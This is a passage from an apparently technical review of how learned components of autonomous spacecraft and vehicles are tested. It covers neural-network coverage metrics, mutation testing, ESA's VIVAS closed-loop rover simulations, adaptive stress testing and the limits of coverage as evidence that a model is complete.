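*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), an early criticism of coverage metrics, argues that previous methods probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared neuron coverage with robustness, estimated as how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. The correlations were between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust.

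Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They modified two standard methods for producing adversarial examples so that the methods also tried to raise neuron coverage, and varied the weight given to this goal. They then compared coverage with three properties of the tests, using different networks, methods and thresholds. They left the four handwritten-digit networks out of the comparison with naturalness, which they judged by two measures designed for natural images:

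| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images that caused an error | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread | 3 | 21 | 64 |

The experiment's design may exaggerate the harm from raising neuron coverage. The program that generated the images had to cause errors and raise coverage at once, so giving coverage more weight left less effort for causing errors. On average, 65% of images caused an error when coverage had no weight, and 35% did at the highest weight. This is good evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about existing test sets, where nobody has distorted the images to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the metric useless.

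Other researchers assembled test sets from existing images. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes 200 sets of 1,000 images with different shares of adversarial examples. Sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with that share, so the sets with more errors tended to have lower coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven metrics, including both kinds of surprise coverage, with the number of faults that subsets of tests revealed. It concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

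Coverage and the ability to reveal faults can be negatively correlated because, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out, a test set made up of difficult cases may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested, which keeps its coverage low. They object to treating the two as the same thing, and to the field's reliance on adversarial examples as its faults. Faults also come from developers' mistakes in code, training settings and data. An attacker is unlikely to alter the images from a lander's camera, so the lander's engineers should care more about mistakes caused by shadows, glare and dust.

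### The case for the defence

Some researchers have replied that neuron coverage finds different faults, though they accept that it is a poor predictor. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided methods with methods that search directly for errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended that work, and found that retraining a network on the errors from direct searches did not repair the defects that coverage-guided methods had exposed. A team might therefore use both methods, even if coverage does not indicate how many faults remain.

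Other papers argue that the original metric counts the wrong things. *NPC* (2022) traces the chain of neurons behind a decision, much as a programmer traces the path a program takes. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that covered more "critical pathways" failed more often in every network tested. That method is designed to locate faults, so the result supports counting carefully selected neurons more than counting all of them.

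The evidence for surprise coverage is mixed but stronger than the evidence for neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites work in which surprise coverage rose with error detection and metrics based on neuron outputs did not. It also cites a comparison in which surprise coverage responded better to natural errors. These findings conflict with the 2021 comparison of seven metrics, and researchers have no shared set of real faults they could use to resolve the conflict.

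The most careful recent experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested language models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. To these they added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. If coverage reflected errors, it should have risen much more in the second case. For models such as Llama 2, the results included the following:

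| Metric | Rise after adding harmless changes | Rise after adding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Range coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |

Across all metrics and model types, errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless changes did. Some of the differences were statistically significant but too small to be of much use. Anyone who saw only the 22-point rise in boundary coverage might have concluded that the metric was excellent at detecting errors.

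The metrics tracked variety better. Coverage rose as expected with the diversity of the texts in 26 of 33 combinations of metric and model type, and with the number of categories in 30. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), however, had found many metrics insensitive to both diversity and defects. Ren and colleagues recommend using several metrics together to supplement other tests.

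A team can therefore treat low coverage as a sign that its test images may be too similar, but reaching high coverage does not justify ending the tests. The ECSS handbook gives no minimum percentage, and none of these experiments supports setting one.

### Planting faults to score the tests

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests can detect faults. Engineers make many copies of a program, introduce a small fault into each and run the tests on all of them. The faulty copies are called mutants. *DeepMutation* (2018), which applied the idea to neural networks, explains that a test set kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original's:

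mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

Engineers can make mutants of a network in two main ways. They can alter the trained network, for example by changing some weights, which is quick but does not resemble the mistakes developers make. Or they can introduce a mistake before training, such as wrong labels or missing data, and retrain the network. The DeepCrime tool takes the second approach, introducing mistakes based on real faults that researchers have catalogued.

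DeepCrime also varies the size of each mistake. *DeepMetis* (2021) gives an example in which the tool deletes part of the training data. When it used the training images as tests, they could detect the damage once 10% of the data was missing. The separate test set needed 25%. With 99% as the largest possible deletion, the score is the share of detectable deletions that the test set also detects:

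(0.99 − 0.25) ÷ (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.74 ÷ 0.89 = 0.83

A team could use such a score to choose between two sets of test images. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues made 101 mutants of a photograph classifier, and the standard test set killed 44. They then altered the images slightly, without changing how the original network classified any of them, and the altered set killed 46. The gain is small, but it shows that altered images can be useful tests even when the network still classifies them correctly. The changes can move an image closer to the point where its classification would change, so that it reveals small differences between networks.

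The survey of coverage-guided testing cites a comparison in which mutation testing was more sensitive to errors than either neuron coverage or surprise. But the usefulness of a mutation score depends on the faults planted in the network. *TEASMA* (2023) therefore requires evidence that the score predicts fault detection for the specific network before engineers use it to judge their tests.

A test suite can also score 100% and still miss a fault in the original network. In the small network that computes |x|, changing any one weight alters the output at 1 or −1, so tests at those two inputs kill every such mutant. They miss the failure at 5 because the original and its mutants all lack a limit on the output.

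Retraining the mutants takes the most computing time. Pei and colleagues noted in 2017 that training one large image classifier could take seven days on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training 101 mutants one after another would take almost two years. Newer processors are faster and can work in parallel, but each additional mutant still adds computation. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes a substitute that needs less computation and measures how widely the test images of each class are spread in the network's feature space. The measure was tried on mutants based on 15 of 92 known fault types.

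### Few applications to spacecraft vision

Most of this evidence comes from handwritten digits, small photographs, road scenes and text. Few published studies apply activation-based coverage to spacecraft vision, where researchers usually evaluate their networks in other ways.

*Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) concerns pose estimation, which means working out another spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. It compares three types of network, trained on images altered in different ways, by their speed and their accuracy on images unlike those used in training. One of the three, ViTPose, is a transformer, so Ren and colleagues' findings may apply to it, although findings about text might not hold for images. Accuracy on unfamiliar images is more useful to a mission than the share of active neurons, but it does not show which combinations of lighting,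 distance and orientation are missing from the images.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) is the closest example for Mars. The study trains a network on AI4MARS, a set of labelled pictures of the Martian surface, to mark sand, bedrock and rocks for a rover. Its method, DESIGNATE, searches for useful test scenes in a simulator, which also supplies the correct labels, and uses a second network to make the simulated pictures look more realistic. The study evaluates the pictures by how well they test the network and how much retraining on them improves it, not by the neurons they activate.

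Engineers could still use surprise scores when testing a similar network that marks boulders and steep slopes for a lander. Labelling thousands of real images by hand is slow, so they could use the scores to label the least familiar ones first. They would also need to label a random sample of the rest, because a network can be wrong about a familiar scene. Any images they then use to retrain the network can no longer serve as tests.

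## Measuring coverage in closed-loop simulation

The networks in those experiments received a fixed set of test inputs, but on a spacecraft a wrong answer often affects the next input. Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a dead satellite one metre to the side of its intended line. Software estimates this offset from each camera image, and the thrusters move the spacecraft back by the estimated amount. If every estimate is 10% too large, the first correction leaves the spacecraft 10 centimetres off on the other side, the second leaves it one centimetre off, and the offset keeps shrinking towards zero.

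Suppose the image processing is slow, so each correction uses the picture before the latest one. With the same 10% error, the spacecraft swings 1.2 metres to the other side, then 1.43 metres back, then 1.69 metres, and so on. Replaying recorded pictures would show the same 10% error in both cases, but only a closed-loop test would show that the slower system loses control.

According to *A Practical Framework*, traditional spacecraft testing often uses recorded data and checks mainly whether the code runs correctly on the flight hardware. But the behaviour of autonomous software also depends on timing, on the programs that pass messages between components, and on how sensors and actuators respond to commands. Engineers therefore need to test a component again inside a simulated spacecraft.

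The pass criteria may also change. ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of path-finding software that must stay 100 centimetres from obstacles when tested alone, while the complete rover must stay only 50 centimetres away. The difference presumably leaves room for errors in steering and position.

### How VIVAS generates scenarios

That presentation reports the results of VIVAS, an ESA study on testing autonomous systems that contain learned components. A consortium led by the company Solenix carried out the study between May 2022 and June 2023. The team used 3DROV, a rover simulator with models from the ExoMars mission, to simulate a rover approaching a drilling site and collecting a sample.

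Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) divides the method into four stages: generating abstract scenarios, making them concrete, simulating them and monitoring the results. In more detail, it works like this:

1. An engineer writes an abstract model of the rover and its environment in the language of the SMV model checker. It leaves out most of the physics. For example, it can represent the rover's position as one square of a grid, with squares three metres wide.
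2. The engineer lists the conditions of interest, such as the rover's path and the time of day. Each combination of conditions is one abstract scenario.
3. For each scenario, a program gives the model checker the claim that the scenario cannot occur. If the claim is false, the checker's counterexample is a sequence of steps, or trace, that makes the scenario happen.
4. Another program translates the trace into exact inputs for the simulator. One trace can produce many sets of inputs, because a condition such as "afternoon" includes many possible times.
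5. The simulator runs each set of inputs with the planner and the learned components in place.
6. A monitor examines the record of the run.

Engineers normally use a model checker to find errors in a model, as they did with planner models. Here they give it a claim they expect to be false, to get the counterexample. This has an advantage over a plain table of conditions like the one for the wildfire detector, because the checker works out how the rover can get into each situation and finds no trace for combinations that the model rules out.

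The monitor checks whether the rover satisfied the property under test, such as finishing its plan in time, and whether the intended scenario occurred. There are four possible outcomes, which ESA labels OK, KO or WARNING:

| | Intended scenario occurred | Intended scenario did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Property satisfied | OK: the rover passed a relevant test | WARNING: the rover behaved well, but in a different situation, so the scenario remains untested |
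| Property violated | KO: the rover failed in a situation the engineers wanted to test | WARNING: the rover failed in a situation the engineers had not planned |

After a KO, engineers look for the fault in the rover's software. After a WARNING with the property satisfied, they look in the test, since the abstract model or the translation may be too crude to produce the scenario. After a WARNING with the property violated, they check both the software and the test, because the failure may be real and the abstract model did not predict what the rover would do.

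The second check makes a rough abstract model usable. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) explain in a later paper on the method, *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, that the monitor does not rely on the abstract model of the component under test. If that model is wrong, some runs will miss their scenarios, but the monitor will not count those scenarios as covered. However, the method assumes the simulator is accurate, so it cannot detect differences between the simulator and a real flight.

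### What the rover tests found

The team first tested a learned component that estimates how long the rover's drive electronics need to warm up before the motors can start. The planner uses this estimate to schedule activities, so an error changes what the rover does next. An underestimate can make a plan fail, and an overestimate wastes time and power.

ESA reports that the estimates were adequate when the rover collected samples. When the rover also had to drive, the system seemed to overestimate the time and resources needed, especially in good light. The team suggested retraining the component on longer drives and checking the separate estimate of solar power. Tests on different soils showed no problem. The training data came from an engineering formula for the warm-up time, so the component could at best reproduce that formula.

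The second component was a novelty detector, which looks for unusual objects in the rover's pictures. It divides each picture into patches, which an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs. The team trained the autoencoder on 1,200 simulated pictures of ordinary terrain, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. If any patch differs from its reconstruction by more than a set threshold, the detector reports the picture as novel.

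To measure detection, the team combined two paths, three times of day, six target positions and three target types into 108 scenarios. To measure false alarms, it sent the rover over the whole terrain with no targets.

| | Network alone | Network in the simulated rover |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.80 | 0.55 (60 of 108 scenarios) |
| False alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.04 (5 of 132 images) |

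ESA attributes the lower detection probability to "uncertainties and inaccuracies that emerge at system level". One likely cause is the view, since the rover's path and camera determined how well it saw each target, whereas the data for testing the network alone included 219 patches that all showed a novel feature. The figures may also count different things, because the 0.55 is a share of scenarios and ESA does not specify whether the 0.80 refers to patches or whole images. The presentation gives no results by position, time of day or target type, so engineers cannot tell whether the 48 misses were spread evenly or came mostly from, say, the most distant positions.

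There were fewer false alarms than the roughly 21 that a rate of 0.16 would have produced in 132 images. But ESA warns against relying on this lower rate because the terrain was only a 3 × 3 grid. With about 15 images per square, many of them probably showed much the same ground.

ESA nevertheless suggests that engineers could lower the novelty threshold, accepting more false alarms in return for more detections. This would rely on the false alarm rate of 0.04, which ESA itself warns about. The rate might already be much higher on more varied terrain.

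In these runs, the rover only reported what it found and continued along its path, so a missed target did not change the next picture. The drop from 0.80 to 0.55 therefore shows the effect of putting the network into a rover, not of feedback from the network's mistakes. A third set of tests included this feedback. When the detector found something, the rover interrupted its plan, drove to the object, analysed it, returned and resumed the plan. It managed this for objects that were not too far away. The team recommended further tests with false detections, which are more harmful here because the rover would use time and power driving to an ordinary rock.

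### Scenarios that never happened

Solenix suggested that ESA consider building VIVAS into larger systems, such as the digital twin or the ground control system for the ExoMars rover, and ESA's page on the study lists digital twins among the intended follow-on activities. The detailed follow-on by Goyal and colleagues, however, is about cars, and it shows how much the coverage planned for a closed-loop campaign can differ from the coverage the simulator produces.

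The researchers tested four learned driving programs on a motorway in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The tested car stayed in the middle lane while two other cars moved around it. The researchers divided the space around the tested car into eight cells. Each scenario specified which cells the other two cars had to occupy at one moment and at a later one. This gives 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios, and the researchers selected 144 of them.

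The model checker found traces for all 144 selected scenarios, which is 100% coverage in the abstract model, although two took longer than the original limit of 1,000 seconds. The researchers then ran each scenario in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, for a total of 1,728 runs per driving program. They counted a scenario as covered if it occurred in at least one of its 12 runs.

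| Driving program | Scenarios covered, of 144 | Runs that matched their scenario, of 1,728 | Runs with a crash into a car ahead | Runs that missed the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 229 |
| TF++ | 86 | 610 | 228 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 743 |

Even the best result was only 62.5%, partly because the simulated cars moved differently from those in the abstract model. The model limited acceleration to 5.6 metres per second squared, a value the researchers had estimated by eye from the literature, but some CARLA cars reached 12. The tested car's speed also varied by up to one metre per second. The other cars followed fixed instructions and did not adjust to this variation, so they sometimes failed to reach the required cells.

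The program being tested also affects which situations the test covers. TCP had by far the fewest crashes, but this doesn't show that it is the safest, because it stopped whenever another car came close in a neighbouring lane and so rarely got into the situations that the researchers wanted to test. A spacecraft that retreats whenever its distance estimate is uncertain may similarly pass hundreds of simulated approaches without ever coming within ten metres of its target.

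Most crashes also happened in runs that did not match their intended scenario. Matching runs accounted for only about a third of the crashes for Interfuser and TF++, and for 18 of 222 for LAV. The rest would count as WARNINGs with the property violated. A team that discarded every run that didn't match its scenario would have lost most of the crashes it found.

Coverage also depends on how strictly the monitor compares a run with its scenario. The abstract model treats cars as points, but the simulator gives them length and width. To compensate, the researchers extended each cell by three metres at the front and back when checking the runs. This is reasonable, but larger cells are easier to match, so engineers need to publish such tolerances with the coverage figure.

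### Requested, realised and valid coverage

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to separate these quantities. It deals with road vehicles tested in world models, which are simulators that generate traffic and camera images in response to the car's actions. Such a simulator may not generate the scene requested. For example, a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with no pedestrians.

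Requested conditions are those the engineers asked for, and realised conditions are those that occurred. A realised condition counts as valid only if it comes from a plausible run that is neither a duplicate nor the result of a simulator fault:

realised coverage = requested conditions that occurred ÷ all requested conditions

valid coverage = requested conditions that occurred in valid runs ÷ all requested conditions

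Suppose a team requests 108 rover scenarios, the monitor confirms that 90 occurred, and in nine of those the rover sank through the ground because of an error in the terrain file. Realised coverage is 90/108, or 83%, and valid coverage is 81/108, or 75%. A report that gave only the number of requests would imply 100%. ESA's published results for the novelty detector give 108 scenarios and 60 detections, but not the number of runs in which the monitor confirmed the intended scenario.

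Cui and colleagues tried their accounting on DriveArena, a simulator whose world model generates the camera images. They tested two driving programs with two run lengths, six descriptions of the conditions and 15 routes, for a total of 360 requests. Of these, 304 produced complete runs and 56 partial ones. Longer runs failed more often. One program, UniAD, completed 84 of 90 runs lasting 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 lasting 7.5 seconds.

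In one group of 15 longer runs, UniAD produced no driving decisions at all, so someone who counted only crashes might have recorded 15 safe runs. The 304 complete runs are evidence only that the software worked from start to finish, and Cui and colleagues do not claim that they show the images were realistic or the cars drove safely.

Simulator faults can also look like failures of the component. In a separate collection of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, Cui and colleagues classed 690 as artefacts, meaning the simulation itself had caused them. In one example, a car makes an emergency stop because two pieces of road on the map do not connect.

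### Searching for likely failures

Engineers can use a simulator to cover a list of scenarios or to search for failures directly. They often begin with random simulation, but Lipkis and Agogino (2023), of NASA's Ames Research Center, point out that it is difficult to cover even a small fraction of the possible states with random runs, especially over long periods or with several vehicles.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. "Adaptive" refers to the search, which learns from earlier runs, and the component under test need not be adaptive. Lee (2018) demonstrated the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Failures are sometimes unavoidable in an unpredictable environment, so Lee wanted to know which were most likely, as well as whether one could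 occur.

The search treats the test as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current choice. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search program begins each step by choosing a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a gust of wind. The simulator applies it, lets the component respond, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The search program does not need information about the component's internal workings.

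*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal mathematically:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state at each step, a is the disturbance, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the probability of independent disturbances is a product, so the reward uses logarithms:

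score of a run = sum of log p(disturbance) + final reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the final reward as a constant, usually zero, if the run ends in failure, and −d otherwise, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing. Without the miss distance, the search would have no guidance until it happened to find its first failure.

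Suppose a spacecraft makes four navigation errors in a row during an approach, and it fails if they add up to six metres in one direction. Each error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one metre. An error of x metres contributes −x²/2 to the score, leaving out a constant shared by all runs.

| Errors in metres | Total drift | Score from likelihood |
|---|---|---|
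| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 (failure) | −18 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 (failure) | −4.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 (no failure) | −2 |

The four moderate errors are about 730,000 (e¹³·⁵) times more likely than the single huge one, so the search would lead engineers to a run of ordinary errors in the same direction, which they might overlook if they tested only extreme values. Random simulation would also find a failure about once in 740 runs. But if the limit were 12 metres, it would find one only about once in a billion runs, and a directed search would be much more useful.

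If the miss penalty is too small, the search can return a near miss instead of a failure. With a penalty of one point per metre, the third sequence, which misses failure by two metres, scores −2 − 2 = −4, which is better than the −4.5 for the most likely failure. With ten points per metre, the near miss scores −22 and the failure scores higher.

For spacecraft, *A Practical Framework* places adaptive stress testing in early, simple simulations, where each run takes little computing time. More detailed simulations can then show whether a failure persists when effects such as actuator limits are modeled. The paper cites a 2026 study by Behrendt, Mangel and colleagues that combines adaptive stress testing with combinatorial testing. The study concerns a neural network that controls a spacecraft under runtime assurance, the onboard logic that overrides unsafe commands.

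Lee also describes a differential version, which searches for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. A team could use it to compare two releases of a controller and find situations where the new one performs worse.

### Many failures, little coverage

The two methods are worth combining because adaptive stress testing alone can miss whole types of failure. Lipkis and Agogino's *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023) notes that adaptive stress testing's solutions correspond to the mode, or highest point, of the failure distribution. Once the search has found the most likely failure, little drives it to explore others, so it may return many versions of the same slow drift and never try a stuck thruster valve.

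The most likely single sequence may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose the worst drift sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 5,000 different stuck-valve sequences each have a probability of one in ten million. Together, the valve failures have a probability of one in 2,000, but each one scores lower than the drift sequence.

Cui and colleagues measured a similar effect by selecting 100 of their 1,219 events in different ways. Their coverage score uses both individual event features, such as interaction type and risk level, and pairs of features.

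| How the 100 events were chosen | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Greatest added coverage | 17 | 58 | 0.24 |
| At random | 15 | 55 | 0.24 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 0.23 |

Selecting completed runs by risk alone gave 100 valid failures but covered less than half as much as random selection. Most of the runs selected by coverage alone were simulator faults. WM-Cov rewards risk, realism and new coverage, and penalizes repetition and likely artefacts. The experiment did not search for new runs, but a search that rewards only risk could easily have poor coverage too.

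Cui and colleagues therefore want engineers to publish an adequacy report instead of a single score. For each component, simulator, type of scenario and test budget, it contains:

- realised and valid coverage
- the number of valid failures and of different failure modes
- the number of artefacts, invalid runs and runs that missed the requested conditions
- the average risk and realism of the runs
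- precision, which is valid failures ÷ (valid failures + unusable runs)

In the table above, the selection by coverage has a precision of 17/(17 + 58), or 0.23, while WM-Cov has a precision of 1, even though the two selections have nearly equal coverage scores.

The report is also meant to help engineers decide when to stop running simulations. Under the proposed rule, they can stop when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new failure modes, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artefacts are rare, and no required condition is missing. Cui and colleagues tried a simpler version on an artificial collection of runs, leaving out the checks on the failure rate and missing conditions. WM-Cov reached the stopping point after 66 runs, and selection by coverage after 109. Selection by risk also stopped early, but only because it kept finding the same kinds of failure.

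Engineers choose the thresholds in this rule, and people have to judge which runs are valid. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 events, only 41% matched exactly. The labels matched on which events were artefacts but often differed on which failures were duplicates. Two teams could therefore examine the same runs and count different numbers of separate failures.

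## What coverage can show about whether a model is complete

Every coverage metric divides by the number of items in a list, such as constraints, neurons or scenarios. Suppose a domain model has ten constraints and the tests exercise nine, so coverage is 90%. If an engineer deletes the untested constraint, which forbids transmitting while a thruster fires, coverage rises to 100% with the same tests. But the model is worse, because the planner may now schedule a transmission during a burn.

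Test completeness and model completeness are therefore different quantities. Let M be the set of items in the model, T the items the tests exercise, and R the items that matter to the claim:

test coverage = |T ∩ M| ÷ |M|

model completeness = |R ∩ M| ÷ |R|

Engineers know T and M but don't fully know R, because if they did, they would add the missing items to the model. They therefore can't calculate the second quantity from T and M alone.

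R also depends on the claim, so a complete model does not have to include all the physics. Agia and colleagues warn that a detailed onboard model may predict more accurately than the control goals require. A planner that schedules radio contacts can probably ignore how sunlight bends the camera mount, but software that points the camera may need to account for it.

### Four meanings of full coverage

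A team that reports 100% coverage could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Can a metric establish it? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The tests check every requirement | Yes, for the written requirements | Each test really checks its requirement |
| The tests exercise every model element | Yes | The tool lists and records the elements correctly |
| The tests sample all operating conditions | Only for the listed conditions | The list includes every parameter that matters, and the component behaves alike within each class |
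| The model represents all relevant effects | No | A metric would need a complete list of effects, which is the thing in question |

The second claim is the easiest to establish because a program can read the list from the model. The first depends on people writing the requirements. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Lin and Logsdon consider complete specifications impractical for learned behaviour that varies with context. The third fails if the list lacks a parameter that matters, such as the thread timing behind the Remote Agent's deadlock.

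### A coverage index of 1 with two regions missing

A study of a stunt-driving controller shows how far a coverage figure can be from what the tests found. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives on forwards. They varied six parameters in the CARLA driving simulator:

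| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds |
| Reverse speed at which the car starts to steer | 6, 10, 14, 18 metres per second |
| Heading change at which it counter-steers | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | Day, night |
| Further driving after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 seconds |

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 combinations. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10° of 180° and had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the end. The researchers ran every combination once, and 195 passed.

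They then replayed a search that needed fewer trials. It tried the extremes of each range first, narrowed down the places where a pass changed to a failure, probed the middle of the grid, and finally tried every neighbour of each passing trial. It stopped after 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 passes. Its coverage index was

index = Σ wₖ × (values of parameter k tried ÷ all values of parameter k)

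where the weights wₖ add up to 1. The search had tried every value of every parameter, so the index was 1.

The index could not show the missing passes because it measures coverage of each parameter separately. No parameter has more than four values, so four well-chosen trials would also give an index of 1 and leave 1,148 combinations untried.

The 14 missing passes were in two small regions, both with counter-steering at 75°. At 18 metres per second, only two of the 96 combinations pass, and the search tried 32 without finding either. At 14 metres per second, 12 pass, and the search tried 36 without finding any. Had it picked those 36 at random, it would have had only a 0.2% chance of missing all 12. The search therefore missed the passes because of where it sampled, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues recommend more trials in the middle of the grid.

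Pairwise coverage would not have helped. It would have counted both regions as covered, because the search had tried each pair of speed and heading in them many times. It would have marked the pair of 18 metres per second and 90° as uncovered, because the search never tried it, but no trial with that pair passes.

The researchers also calculated what share of the passing combinations next to a failing one the search had found, which they called boundary coverage. All 195 passing combinations were next to a failing one, and the search had found 181 of them, so boundary coverage was 0.928. This figure does reveal the omission, but calculating its denominator requires running all 1,152 trials, which a search is meant to avoid.

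This omission was fairly harmless, since it would only lead drivers to avoid some settings that work. The search tests every neighbour of a passing trial, so it can miss an isolated safe region but not a failure next to a pass it has found. A search with the opposite weakness could miss dangerous settings and still have an index of 1.

Even the full grid tests only the parameters it includes. In fog, 4.9% of trials passed, compared with 20.1% in clear weather. But the cars in the fog trials were already rolling at about 0.5 metres per second when the trials began. Starting speed was not one of the grid's parameters, so nobody can tell whether it or the fog caused the lower pass rate. Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their list of failure modes is not exhaustive and leaves out actuator faults, sensor errors and other road users.

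### Changing what training kept fixed

To find out what a list lacks, engineers need other evidence, which they can get by testing a learned component in conditions that its developers never varied. The stunt controller had succeeded in 90.11% of runs during development, all on dry asphalt from one starting condition. Across the grid, 18.7% of trials completed the turn and 16.9% passed both criteria.

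Part of this fall occurred because the researchers also changed the controller's own switching points, and half of the 12 combinations of speed and heading never worked. But even the best combination passed only 56.2% of its trials, partly because of the wait before the manoeuvre. After a wait of 0.5 seconds, no trial passed in any weather, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Training had always begun from the same state, so the developers had no reason to notice that the starting state mattered.

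A team testing a lander's camera software could withhold one type of terrain or one simulator from the developers. A large drop in performance there would show that the training data lacked something. But somebody still has to think of the condition to withhold, so it helps if that person did not write the original list of conditions.

### Comparing predictions with reality

Measurements can reveal an effect that nobody thought to vary. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper. Its heading changed by 179.3° and 170.7°, close to the average of 181.6° in the simulated trials that passed. The forces did not match:

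| | Simulated passes, average | Real turn 1 | Real turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways acceleration, m/s² | 17.03 | 1.55 | 4.88 |
| Peak roll | 0.25° | 2.63° | 1.94° |

The real car was slower, which explains some of the difference in acceleration. Lower sideways acceleration should also make a car lean less, but the real car leaned about eight to eleven times more than the simulated one. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. All 1,152 trials used that suspension, so even the complete grid could not have exposed the error.

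For an unvisited world, this comparison may be possible only on arrival. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft found the asteroid Bennu much rockier than expected. The team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental camera-based method. On Mars, the InSight lander's heat probe failed to reach its target depth, probably because the soil held together less than expected, and the first rock that the Perseverance rover tried to sample crumbled to powder.

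Before the software flies, engineers can make comparisons that require fewer resources, as the EO-1 team did with recorded operations and the VIVAS team with planned scenarios.

### Independent review

A reviewer who understands what a model is for can notice an omission even if every test passes. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) provides some evidence for this, although its reviewers were language models, not people. The study used 12 planning models to which other researchers had added errors by inserting or deleting conditions and effects of actions. Each planning model came with test plans that should work and others that should fail.

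A conventional repair program searched for the smallest set of changes that would make every test pass. It always found one, but on average it recovered only 41% of the true corrections. Many different models can pass the same tests, and the program had no information about which one the designers had intended.

The language model GLM 5.2 recovered 83% of the corrections by reading the faulty planning models without the tests. It could use the names of actions and facts, which the repair program ignored. However, its repaired models passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% for one planning model, so a review cannot replace testing. The planning models are public, so GLM 5.2 may have been trained on them.

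The experiment did not test the hardest kind of omission, because Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher did not allow repairs to introduce new kinds of facts. For example, a reviewer could restore a missing rule about an open door but could not add temperature to a model that had no way to represent it.

Two independent reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many omissions both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 omissions and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's omissions, so the 15 may be about half of all omissions. That suggests 30 in total, of which the two have found 25, leaving about 5. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all omissions are equally easy to find. Two reviewers with the same training may overlook the same effects, which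 makes the estimate too low.

### Omissions made on purpose

Engineers can also delete a constraint from a copy of the model and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that the constraint is missing. As with the Remote Agent, the oracle must not rely on the model under test.

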